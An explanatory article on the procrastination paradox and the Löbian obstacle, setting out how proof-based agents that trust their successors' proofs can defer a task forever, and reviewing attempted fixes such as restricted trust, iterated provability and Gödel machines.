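# The procrastination paradox and other failures of self-trusting formal agents

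## Proof-based agents and what it takes to trust a successor

The procrastination paradox is a failure of reasoning in idealised agents that act only on mathematical proof. Such an agent can leave a job to a successor, which is either another agent or a later version of itself. If the agent trusts its successor's proofs too readily, it can prove that the successor will get the job done, and so leave the job to it. Each successor reasons the same way about the next, and the job never gets done. If the agent trusts those proofs too little, it cannot justify handing over to any successor, even an exact copy of itself. The problem belongs to mathematical logic and decision theory, and most of its difficulty comes from two theorems about what formal theories can prove about themselves, one by Kurt Gödel (1931) and one by Martin Löb (1955).

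Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem in 2013, with self-modifying AI in mind. A program that rewrites its own code may go through many versions, and we would like the first version to guarantee something about all the later ones. Proof seems to be the strongest guarantee available, so they asked whether an agent that requires proof before it acts could approve a successor that does the same.

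In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend it as a starting point because it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and the agent has to judge its successor's source code.

### An agent that acts on proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the only firm requirement is that an algorithm can decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a computer can check it line by line. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which has a handful of axioms about counting, adding and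 multiplying whole numbers, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction contributes infinitely many axioms, one for each formula that can express a property, but an algorithm can still recognise them.

A proof-based agent has a fixed theory T and a goal, and it takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. If it finds no such proof, it takes a harmless action that its designers chose beforehand.

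Fallenstein and Soares split this agent into two parts. A "suggester", which may be very clever and is not fully trusted, proposes an action together with a proof, and a simple checker verifies the proof. The proof must show that the proposed action has at least as high an expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) as a fixed fallback action, such as doing nothing. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback. The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only on proof that the rewrite is an improvement. It is attractive because, as long as the theorems of T are true, the agent does at least as well in expectation as it would by taking the fallback, however devious the suggester is.

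Reasoning about agents like this inside T requires statements in T about proofs. Gödel gave every formula, and every list of formulas, a code number. Checking a proof is a computation, and arithmetic can express any computation, so there is an arithmetical formula for "n codes a proof in T of the formula with code m". The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* then defines "T proves φ" as "some number n codes a proof in T of φ". This is a sentence about whole numbers, which can appear in T's own proofs like any other. Logicians abbreviate it to □φ.

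A Σ1 statement has the form "some number passes this mechanical check", and a single example proves it. For instance, "some number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1" is a Σ1 statement. A Π1 statement, such as "no number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1", has the form "every number passes this mechanical check". A single counterexample refutes it, but successful checks, however many, don't prove it. Salehi (2022) recalls in *On Gödel’s “Much Weaker” Assumption* that PA proves every true Σ1 statement, since the check on the example can be carried out within PA. In particular, when PA proves φ, it also proves □φ. There is no such guarantee for true Π1 statements.

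### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a theory of arithmetic is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. The Π1 statement in the last paragraph therefore expresses "PA is consistent" in the language of arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic (PA has more than enough) does not prove its own consistency.

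Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if it proves only statements that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory would prove 0 = 1, which is false. But a consistent theory can be unsound. The standard example is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which Raatikainen gives in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, a post to a logic mailing list.

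If PA is consistent, then so is the theory formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA alone would refute it and thereby prove PA's consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem if PA is consistent. Yet the new theory proves the Σ1 statement that some number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1, which is false under the same assumption.

The falsehood never leads to a contradiction inside the theory, because the theory never proves which number it is. For each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, it proves that the number does not code such a proof. But these separate refutations don't add up to a proof that no number does. That would take a single general argument covering every number, and by Gödel's theorem PA has no such argument. Gödel called such a theory ω-inconsistent, meaning that it proves that some number has a property while also refuting the property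 for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. No sound theory is ω-inconsistent, but Salehi presents a proof, which he credits to Georg Kreisel, that ω-consistent theories can still prove falsehoods, though only ones of a more complicated form than Σ1.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms hold, and every consistent theory of this kind has one. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of PA. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" must also have a model, and that model contains a "number" that codes a proof of 0 = 1. This cannot be an ordinary number, so the model must contain extra elements that are larger than all the ordinary numbers but still obey every axiom of PA. Logicians call this a nonstandard model.

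Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, examines what this bogus proof consists of. In the model, some number codes the list of axioms from which the contradiction follows. If that number were an ordinary one, the list would be a finite list of real axioms of PA. But PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, and whatever PA proves holds in the model, so no contradiction could follow from that list. The code must therefore be one of the extra numbers, and Pruss shows that the list must then contain an item that is not an axiom of PA, or even a formula, because it would be infinitely long. The nonstandard and standard models differ on whether PA is consistent partly because they differ on what counts as an axiom of PA.

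This matters to an agent that bases its actions on proofs. Suppose an agent reasons in PA plus "PA is inconsistent", and its goal is to make a bell ring. Somebody offers it a machine that searches through all the proofs of PA and rings the bell if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The agent proves that switching on the machine will make the bell ring, so it switches the machine on, and the bell never rings. The agent never runs into a contradiction, but consistency was not enough, because it also needed the theorem it acted on to be true.

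### What the parent has to prove

Suppose a parent agent that uses theory T is considering whether to build a successor that acts only on proofs in a theory S. As with any other action, the parent needs a proof in T that building the successor achieves the goal. But the parent does not know what the successor will do. To find out, it would generally have to do all of the successor's thinking itself, which would leave little point in building one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the general problem of reasoning about and trusting agents much smarter than oneself "Vingean reflection".

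What the parent does have is the successor's code, and the natural argument runs like this:

1. The successor takes an action only after finding a proof in S that the action achieves the goal.
2. So, whatever action b the successor takes, it is provable in S that b achieves the goal.
3. If it is provable in S that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal.
4. So whatever the successor does achieves the goal, and therefore building the successor achieves it.

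The parent can learn when the successor acts by reading its code, but reading the code does not justify the step from "it is provable that b works" to "b works". That step amounts to the claim that the theory S does not prove falsehoods about which actions work, which is a claim about S rather than the successor's design. Human designers tend to make the step without noticing because they believe S is sound. Fallenstein and Soares point out that designers rely on this belief when they justify the architecture to themselves, and that one would like the agent to be able to justify a successor by the same argument.

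For the agent to do so, T must contain, for every formula φ, the axiom "if φ is provable in S, then φ". These axioms form the soundness schema for S, and a theory that contains them is said to trust S. The schema needs a separate axiom for each formula because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth (a theorem of Alfred Tarski's), so T cannot state "everything S proves is true" as a single axiom. Fallenstein and Soares use a version with a number variable, "for every n, if φ(n) is provable in S, then φ(n)", so that one axiom covers all the actions the successor might take.

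In their setting the goal is to do at least as well as the fallback, and the parent's proof is a chain of two inequalities:

value of building the successor ≥ value if the successor always took its own fallback action ≥ value of the parent's fallback action

The right-hand inequality is an assumption about the world. The parent has to know that the new fallback is no worse than the old one. The left-hand inequality should follow from the successor's design. For each possible observation, the successor either takes its fallback, so the two values are equal, or has found a proof in S that its chosen action is at least as good as the fallback. In the second case, the parent again needs the soundness schema to conclude that the action really is at least as good.

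PA has a weaker property that looks similar to the one the parent needs, but it isn't enough. Because PA is sound, whenever it proves "PA proves φ" it also proves φ. It doesn't follow that PA proves the conditional "if PA proves φ, then φ", and the chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, from the textbook already mentioned, includes an exercise asking readers to explain why. The difference is roughly one of timing. Once the parent has a finished proof that b works, it can check the proof and needs no trust. But it has to decide whether to build the successor before it has such a proof, and for that it needs the conditional. Knowing only that S is consistent wouldn't help the parent either, at least for a goal like ringing the bell.

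The problem also arises for an agent that does not want to change. In Fallenstein and Soares's framework, the agent's future self is part of the environment, so leaving its code unchanged is also a way of choosing a successor. An agent that cannot establish trust in its successor's proofs therefore has no proof that it is safe to keep running.

### The Löbian obstacle

The obvious choice is to let S be T. An agent satisfied with its own standard of proof should want its successors, and their successors in turn, to keep to that standard. (LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls such repeated building of agents by similar agents "tiling".) T must then contain the soundness schema for T itself, which we will call same-theory trust.

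Löb's theorem concerns any theory T that has mechanically recognisable axioms and contains enough arithmetic, PA again being enough. For every sentence φ:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Here □φ stands for "T proves φ", so □φ → φ expresses T's reliability about φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only for those φ that it already proves, so a consistent T cannot prove it for every φ. Where T does prove the conditional, it is trivial, because its conclusion is already a theorem.

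The Löbian obstacle follows directly. If T has same-theory trust, then one of its axioms is "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. Hence no consistent theory of this kind has same-theory trust, and by the argument above, a proof-based agent that uses such a theory cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same one. Gödel's second theorem gives the same result. Since 0 = 1 is false, the axiom amounts to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable in T. This means that T is consistent, which a consistent T cannot prove.

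Dropping the instance for 0 = 1 and keeping only those about actions and goals does not solve the problem. Löb's theorem is stronger than Gödel's here because it applies to each instance separately. If T proves "if it is provable in T that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal", then T already proves that b achieves the goal, whether b is a good action or a terrible one. Fallenstein and Soares show that for their agent, T would prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

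A stronger successor theory doesn't help. If S includes all the axioms of T, and T can prove that it does, then every proof in T is also a proof in S, so if T trusted S, it would also trust itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe this obstacle as the impossibility of consistently trusting reasoning systems more powerful than oneself. A theory can trust a weaker one, but then each generation of agents reasons with a weaker theory than its maker did.

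A successor can be reliable even if its parent can't prove that it is. Let T be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and suppose that everything ZFC proves about arithmetic and programs is true. A copy of the agent that also uses ZFC will then act only on true theorems. A logician who accepts ZFC can conclude this, but the parent can't, because it would have to prove it within ZFC. Gödel described the logician's position in a 1951 lecture quoted in the textbook, saying that anyone who perceives that some axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so has an insight that can't be derived from those axioms.

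A designer can supply the missing insight by adding same-theory trust to the agent's axioms. The button problem, where the only goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when, shows most clearly what an agent would do with such a theory.

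## The argument by which the button is never pressed

In the button problem, time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no last step. At each step the agent either presses a button or waits. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same code. It wants somebody to press the button at some step and doesn't care when, so pressing at step 0 would fully achieve its goal.

The paradox got its name from a short technical note, Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), which reports work mainly by Marcello Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, announced it in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), together with six other reports from a workshop that December.

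### The agent's reasoning

Fallenstein and Soares gave a simple version of the argument in 2014. With its steps spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Suppose the agent waits now. At the next step its successor, which is the same program, either presses or waits.
2. If the successor presses, that achieves the goal.
3. If the successor waits, it has found a proof that somebody will press the button later, because it never waits without one.
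4. Whatever the successor has proved is true.
5. So if the successor waits, somebody will still press the button later.
6. Somebody presses the button in either case, so the agent can safely wait now.

Only step 4 uses trust in the successor. Steps 1 and 2 describe the problem, and the agent can establish step 3 by reading its own code. The last two steps are ordinary logic.

Call the agent at step 0 "agent 0", the agent at step 1 "agent 1", and so on. Agent 0 does not know what agent 1 will do, but it has the argument above, so it waits. Agent 1 then finds the button unpressed. This is no evidence that anything has gone wrong, because agent 0's argument allowed for it. Agent 1 runs the same program with the same theory, so it can use the same proof, with agent 2 as the successor, and it waits too. Agent 2 waits for the same reason, with agent 3 as its successor.

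None of these proofs identifies a step at which an agent presses the button. Agent 0's conclusion depends on agent 1's proof being correct, agent 1's depends on agent 2's, and so on forever. Agent 0 was right about agent 1's behaviour, since agent 1 did either press the button or find a proof that a later agent would. Agent 0's mistake was to assume that the conclusion of agent 1's proof was true.

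Fallenstein and Soares explain the name by analogy with a person who always plans to do some work "later". The analogy is loose in one respect, because a human procrastinator usually fails to carry out the plan, while each of these agents does exactly what it concludes it should do.

### The formal version

To show that the informal argument can be made rigorous, Fallenstein and Soares put it into their suggester-verifier framework, in which a suggester proposes an action and a simple checker verifies the accompanying proof. The agent observes the same thing at every step, so we can leave observations out of the notation. Its two actions are 1 (press) and 0 (wait). Pressing is the fallback, which the agent takes unless the suggester supplies a valid proof that waiting is at least as good.

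Write EU(1) and EU(0) for the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and π for whichever action the agent's program selects. Then:

EU(1) = 1

EU(0) = EU(π)

The second line defines the value of waiting as the value of what the same agent does next. To get the agent to wait, the suggester needs a proof in the agent's theory T that EU(0) ≥ 1. If T has same-theory trust, there is such a proof:

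1. By inspecting the program, T proves that either π is 1, or it is provable in T that EU(π) ≥ 1.
2. If π is 1, then EU(π) = EU(1) = 1.
3. If it is provable in T that EU(π) ≥ 1, then EU(π) ≥ 1, by the soundness schema.
4. So EU(π) ≥ 1 in both cases.
5. EU(0) = EU(π) by definition, so EU(0) ≥ 1.

Line 3 is the trust step again. The verifier finds nothing wrong with this proof, and the agent waits.

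The agent presses the button if the suggester proposes nothing. But the agent was supposed to be safe with any suggester, and one that proposes waiting at every step can keep it from ever pressing, because the verifier accepts the proof every time.

The definition of EU(0) also does not always determine the value of waiting. If the agent presses at the next step, then π is 1 and the definition correctly gives EU(0) = 1. If the agent waits, then π is 0 and the definition reduces to EU(0) = EU(0), which is true for any value. Waiting forever leaves the button unpressed, so we would want its value to be 0, but the two equations do not require this.

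### Why an agent that uses ZFC presses

Suppose the agent uses ordinary ZFC set theory, with no trust axioms added. If ZFC is consistent, it does not contain the soundness schema for itself, so line 3 of the proof fails. This is the Löbian obstacle. In most problems it is a nuisance, because it stops the agent from approving a harmless successor. In the button problem, an agent that fails to approve its successor takes the fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

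Although this proof fails, ZFC might have another proof that the suggester could use. A short argument rules this out if we add the missing fact that waiting for ever is worth 0. Suppose the agent accepted a proof in ZFC that waiting is as good as pressing. It would then wait, and since its program and situation never change, it would wait at every later step too. The program's run is a finite computation, which ZFC can reproduce line by line, so ZFC would prove that the agent always waits, and hence that waiting is worth 0. But ZFC would also have proved that waiting is worth at least 1, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, the agent never accepts such a proof, and it presses at step 0.

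Waiting one step would have done this agent no harm, because the same program would have pressed at step 1. "Waiting is as good as pressing" is true of the ZFC agent, but only because the agent does not find a proof of it. Similarly, the sentence at the centre of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is true exactly when the theory does not prove it. ZFC can prove the statement about the agent once somebody has run the program to the end and seen that it presses, but the program can't wait for its own output before deciding what to output.

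The protection also depends on which action is the fallback. Suppose the fallback is to do nothing, and the proposed action is to build a successor that would do useful work. The agent again lacks the proof it needs, so the work never gets done. An agent reasoning in ZFC cannot distinguish a successor that would wait forever from one that would do the job. It presses the button in the button problem because the designers made pressing it the fallback.

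### Does the paradox need a contradiction?

A theory with same-theory trust is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including "somebody will press the button". The paradox can therefore seem like just a complicated example of the known fact that inconsistent theories prove false statements.

This correctly describes the formal version above. The argument that the ZFC agent must press also shows where the contradiction appears when the theory has same-theory trust. Such a theory proves that somebody will press, and by working through the program it also proves that nobody will.

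But the agent's reasoning never uses that contradiction. It applies the soundness schema once, to a statement about the value of its successor's action, and reaches its conclusion in five lines. An agent that exploited the inconsistency could prove that any action was best, whereas the argument from trust leads only to waiting. Fallenstein and Soares also point out that the informal argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, however the agent works. They report that versions of it defeated two attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle, one of which replaced proofs with probabilities.

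The argument also works in consistent theories, provided the agents at different steps use different ones. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that trust their future selves without reason as typically "consistent but unsound", and say that such agents put tasks off forever because they can do them later. Each agent's theory can prove that any particular agent waits, but it can't prove that all of them wait. Its claim that the button is eventually pressed therefore never leads to a contradiction, and checking the theory only for consistency would not reveal the error.

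### Pressing whenever it makes no difference

The agent in the button problem waits because it believes that waiting is as good as pressing, not better. One fix is to have it press whenever the two are tied. In the formal version, the suggester must then prove EU(0) > 1 before the agent will wait. Expected utility cannot exceed 1, so a theory with no false theorems cannot prove this, and the agent presses at step 0. Jessica Taylor's *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post about a probabilistic version of the problem, shows the role of the tie. Her agents must press if a later press is less than certain. Otherwise they may either press or wait, and this freedom is the only reason they never press.

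The change gets the button pressed here by altering how the agent breaks ties, but it leaves the trust axioms as they were. A slightly different problem has no tie to break. Suppose each agent gets 1 if a later agent presses, 0.99 if it has to press the button itself, and 0 if nobody presses from its own step onwards. An agent that trusts its successor argues as before that the successor will either press or have a proof that a later agent will. It concludes that a later agent will press either way, so waiting is worth 1 and pressing only 0.99. Every agent therefore strictly prefers to wait, and they all get 0. Without the trust axioms, an agent with no proof of a later press would have pressed and got 0.99.

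The earlier bell example shows the same thing without successors. The agent believed that the machine would ring the bell and that doing nothing would not, so a tie-breaking rule would not have applied. A commenter on a LessWrong post about tiling agents concluded from the procrastination paradox that, in general, an agent's proof that an action will achieve its goal does not guarantee that it will.

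In a reply to a commenter under her own post, Taylor agrees that one can build agents that press the button, but says that those agents lack the trust in successors that the research was looking for. A one-line program can press the button. The button problem tests whether a proposed principle of trust leads an agent to believe false things about its successors.

### The missing base case

Another commenter under Taylor's post objects that the argument is invalid. A proof by induction needs a base case as well as a rule for getting from one case to the next. The agents have the rule, because a press at step 1 or later implies a press at step 0 or later, and the same holds for every later pair of steps. But they have no base case, because no step is known to contain a press. In the commenter's terms, the relation between an agent and its successor is not well-founded, which means that the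 chain of successors can go on for ever. If the chain had to end, he says, the agents would eventually press.

This diagnosis is right about what goes wrong, and the formal version has the same gap because its two equations do not define the value of waiting forever. But the diagnosis does not show that the agent misapplied its rules. The agent moves from "the successor has a proof" to "the proof is right", a step that ordinary arithmetic cannot justify but that the soundness schema makes an axiom. The agent's proof is therefore valid in its own theory, and a more careful verifier would still accept it.

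The commenter mentions two ways to make the chain stop. One is a finite universe. If step 100 is the last and every agent knows it, agent 100 cannot leave the job to anyone, so it presses the button, and every earlier agent was right to expect a press. The other is for the first agent to build in a countdown. Fallenstein and Soares describe a suitable series of theories, in which T0 is ZFC and each later theory has axioms for trusting the one before it. If agent 0 uses T7, agent 1 uses T6, and so on down, each of the first seven agents can prove that it is safe to wait. Agent 7 has only ZFC, which contains no trust axioms, so it presses the button, and the conclusions of all seven proofs are true.

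Agents in the countdown reason about their successors as they do in the original problem, but here their conclusion is true. Trusting a successor's proofs is therefore harmless in some chains, though somebody must fix the number of handovers in advance. Taylor cares about endless chains because we would like each agent to trust the next without such a limit.

### Does it matter if the world is finite?

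Taylor made her remark about agents that simply press the button in reply to a commenter who asked why the paradox is a problem at all. He writes that infinite buck-passing does not seem possible in real life, and that many other decision problems go wrong when an agent can wait as long as it likes. Perhaps the paradox comes from the unlimited time rather than from the agent's self-trust.

The best answer he knows, which he tentatively traces to Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, is that we should want a formal agent to capture how people reason about infinite situations before we rely on its reasoning. Even in the infinite problem, a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button and that the only way to make sure of it is to press now. An agent that misses this has failed to capture how people reason about such situations.

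The answer is persuasive, though it makes the human insight sound more mysterious than it is. A person notices that all the agents are in the same position, so any reason that lets one of them wait lets all of them wait. When every agent runs the same program, this reasoning can also be carried out in a formal theory, and the proof that a ZFC agent must press the button depends on it. This is harder when the agents' theories change from step to step, because it requires a general argument that covers all of them.

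Taylor agrees in her reply that infinite buck-passing is the problem. She thinks one could probably prove that the agents behave well if actions mattered less the further in the future they were, but she is not sure we should want goals like that. The commenter thanks her for clarifying the difference between consistency and soundness, but he still finds the paradox hard to take seriously. He says it may be unreasonable to demand correct answers in infinite situations, because they seem so unlikely and so many methods of reasoning fail on them.

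His doubt has some force, but a finite world doesn't make an agent safe unless the agent's theory includes a last step. Suppose the world will end after step 1,000, but the agents assume that there is always another step. Each agent can still give the argument for waiting, and after a thousand steps nobody has pressed the button. Their failure is partly due to their mistake about how long the world will last. But without the trust axioms, that mistake would have done no harm, because agent 0 would have pressed the button.

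## Self-trust axioms that collapse

The agent in the button problem uses the soundness schema only once, for a statement about its successor's action, so a weaker kind of self-trust might still let one agent approve another. A designer could restrict the schema to statements about actions, relax the standard of proof an agent must meet before acting, or give each agent a slightly different theory. The simplest version of each idea fails, though not always by producing a contradiction.

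### Trusting the theory only about actions

Löb's theorem applies to each instance of the soundness schema separately, so keeping only the instances about actions does not avoid the problem. For example, suppose a theory T has just this axiom about itself: for every action b, if T proves that b is at least as good as the new fallback, then b is at least as good as the new fallback.

Let F be the statement "every action is at least as good as the new fallback". If F is provable, so is the claim about each single action, and by the axiom each of those claims is true. T therefore proves □F → F, and Löb's theorem applies. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof of the theorem line by line. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence is provable in T, then F". Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct L so that T proves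 L ↔ (□L → F). The rest is short:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → F, which is equivalent to L. T also proves □L, because it can check the proof of L. So T proves F.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves □L → □F.
3. Together with the trust axiom □F → F, this gives □L → F.
4. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves F.

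The verifier will now accept any action the suggester submits with the proof of F. For example, if the fallback is to do nothing, the agent will instead accept a plan to demolish the building it is in.

Adding the restricted axiom to T makes F provable. If T proves that some action is worse than the fallback, it refutes F, and the new theory is inconsistent. If T contains too little information about the world to refute F, the new theory may well be consistent, and then the agent approves every action with no contradiction to reveal the mistake.

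The theorem also applies to notions other than proof. Ahrenbach lists four conditions for it: a sentence like L must exist, □ must apply to every theorem, □A and □(A → B) must together imply □B, and □A must imply □□A. If □ means "the agent knows", the usual logics of knowledge meet the last three conditions. They also have the axiom □φ → φ, since nobody can know a falsehood. Adding L to such a logic makes the agent know every statement. The usual logic of belief assumes only that beliefs are consistent, but adding L still produces a contradiction.

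These logics normally avoid the collapse because their languages contain no sentences like L. Ahrenbach objects that people can think about such sentences, and that game theorists already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge ("φ, and everybody knows this"). The second objection is weak, because common knowledge does not refer to itself in the "if" part of a conditional, as L does, and causes no such contradiction. But the first has some force for an agent that reasons about its own source code, because the arithmetic this requires is enough to construct L.

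### Accepting a proof that a proof exists

A designer could keep the axioms and change the condition for acting. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act once it has verified some statement A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. From this report, the machine can conclude that A is provable, but it cannot conclude A. To do that, it must fetch the proof and check every line, although it can already predict that the check will succeed. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine may never finish.

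Weaver's first remedy is to let an agent treat "A is provable" as grounds for any action that A would justify. Repeating this gives a rule of iterated provability. The agent may take action b if T proves "b works" (meaning that b achieves the goal), or proves that "b works" is provable, or that it is provably provable, and so on for any finite number of levels.

If T is sound, this rule is safe. Whenever T proves that "b works" is provable, it really is provable, and so b works. The rule therefore permits only actions that the agent could have justified by an ordinary proof, given enough time. Consistency alone does not make the rule safe. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but it proves that every statement is provable, so the rule permits any action.

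Even in a sound theory T, the rule misses some cases where the agent ought to act. In Weaver's example, T proves "A, or A is provable". A is true either way, but T may not prove A, with or without boxes in front. This can happen when A is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to "this sentence is not provable". "A, or A is provable" is then a logical truth, but a sound T proves neither A nor "A is provable", and adding more boxes doesn't help.

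A similar gap appears with general statements. Suppose the condition for acting is that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. As Weaver explains, T proves that each case of this is provable. If a given number does not code such a proof, a mechanical check shows this, and if it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T can't prove the general statement, which expresses T's consistency.

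Ignoring the boxes altogether would be worse. PA proves Gödel's second theorem, "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". Without the reference to provability, the theorem becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false if PA is consistent.

The rule's main defect for our purposes appears when a parent considers a successor that follows the same rule. Let G be the statement that the successor achieves the goal. The parent can establish from the successor's code that if the successor acts, G is provable at some depth: □G, or □□G, or □□□G, and so on. But the rule requires the parent to prove G with a definite number of boxes, and this result does not specify the number.

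Löb's theorem shows that the parent cannot usefully fill this gap. Suppose T could prove that if G is provable at some depth, then □□□G. In particular, T would prove □□□□G → □□□G. This has the form □X → X, where X is □□□G, so by Löb's theorem T already proves □□□G. The parent would then already be permitted to build the successor without trusting it. The same argument works for any other number of boxes.

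Limiting the depth makes approval possible. If the successor may use at most three boxes, the parent can approve it with four, and the parent's maker would need five. Each generation must therefore have one box fewer than the one before, and the chain of approvals ends when no boxes are left.

Weaver's alternative is a new predicate, "assertible", which means roughly that a statement has a perfect rational justification. By his axioms, "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is, and "A(n) for every n" is assertible exactly when every case is. Anyone who has proved A may infer that A is assertible, but no axiom allows them to infer A from "A is assertible". The axioms also don't assume that every statement is either assertible or not assertible. Weaver shows that such a theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and that it never proves a false arithmetical statement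 assertible if the arithmetic it starts from is sound. If "assertible" counts as permission to act, the two gaps above disappear.

Approving a successor remains harder, because the parent has to accept in advance every judgement the successor might make. One option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For successors that do act, Weaver gives each agent a criterion with one fewer layer of assertibility than its maker's, so the number of layers decreases forever. Ordinary whole numbers can't do this, but a theory can consistently assume numbers that do, because any single proof uses only finitely many of them. The theory's models are then nonstandard, and Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard". His derivation lets each agent activate the next without requiring any of them to finish the job, so in the button problem it would permit every agent to wait.

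### A criterion that everything satisfies

Iterated provability does not transfer because the parent always needs one more box than the successor. A natural repair is to put all the boxes into a single criterion that refers to itself. Let ψ(b) be the statement

"b works, or ψ(b) is provable in T".

The coding that produced L can produce ψ as well. The agent takes b only if it has proved ψ(b).

This criterion transfers from successor to parent. If the successor has proved ψ(b), the parent can infer that ψ(b) is provable. That is the second half of ψ(b), so ψ(b) holds. The parent needs no trust axiom because ψ was defined to make this inference valid.

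But the same inference makes the criterion useless. It lets T prove □ψ(b) → ψ(b) for every action b, so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(b) for every b. An agent that wants to ring a bell can prove ψ of ringing it, ignoring it and melting it down.

T can be sound here. When b doesn't work, ψ(b) is still true because its second half, which says that ψ(b) is provable, is true. In that case ψ(b) amounts to a sentence that asserts only its own provability. The logician Leon Henkin had asked what could be said about such sentences, and Ahrenbach recalls that Löb proved his theorem in answer. They are provable, and therefore true. So the proof of ψ(b) contains no error, but it doesn't show whether b works.

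### An endless series that trusts the next theory

The last idea is to keep the full soundness schema but never apply it to the theory that contains it. In the countdown of the previous section, each agent's theory had trust axioms for a weaker one, until the last agent had none. To let the handovers continue, this approach uses an endless series of theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, each consisting of PA plus the soundness schema for the next. Agent 0 uses T0, agent 1 uses T1, and no agent is the last. Gödel's coding again makes the definition possible, although it looks circular because no theory in the series can be constructed first.

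No theory in the series explicitly trusts itself. Even so, all of them are inconsistent. Let H be the statement "at least one theory in the series is consistent". The derivation takes four steps:

1. One axiom of Tn is "if 0 = 1 is provable in Tn+1, then 0 = 1". So Tn proves that Tn+1 is consistent, and therefore proves H.
2. Add one to every index in that proof, and it becomes a proof of H in Tn+1. This shift works at every place along the series, so PA proves that every theory in the series proves H.
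3. PA plus H therefore proves its own consistency. By H, some theory in the series is consistent, and by step 2 that theory proves everything that PA plus H proves.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA plus H is inconsistent. Every theory in the series includes PA and proves H, so every one of them is inconsistent.

The numbering was meant to remove the self-reference, but H brings it back because H is the same statement for every theory in the series. In a countdown, the second step fails for the last theory, which has no trust axiom from which to prove H. In an endless series built to one pattern, every theory has a trust axiom, so the step always works. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repaired series blocks the contradiction by attaching a condition to each theory's trust axiom.

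### The Gödel machine

These difficulties are relevant to a design that predates the work on the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One works on the task by any ordinary method. The other searches for replacement software and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current software. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The replacement may change any part of the software, including the program that searches for proofs.

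Schmidhuber proves that any such switch is optimal in one sense. If the machine keeps its current software, it continues searching, so the value of keeping that software accounts for any better replacement the machine would find later. A switch that is better than keeping the current software is therefore also better than waiting for those replacements.

Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain an agent of the same kind. They argue that it meets the Löbian obstacle both when it evaluates a new machine and when it evaluates this fallback. Suppose the new machine uses the same theory and differs only in having a faster proof searcher. Its value depends on the changes it will later make. The old machine can prove that the new one will make only changes that the new one has proved useful, but the Löbian obstacle stops the old machine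 from inferring that those changes will be useful.

To prove that switching is strictly better than staying, the old machine must also reason about the value of staying. It can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that its verifier would accept any proposal at all. In that case, the searcher might propose the best possible policy, with a proof that exploits the inconsistency, and the verifier would accept it. The machine would have to exclude this case, and it can't treat it as improbable, because the searcher is a fixed program and the machine's probabilities cover only its environment. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version, in which switching need only be at least as good as staying. That makes an exact copy easy to approve if the loss from switching is negligible, but a real change would still have to do as well as staying would if the searcher proposed the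 best possible policy.

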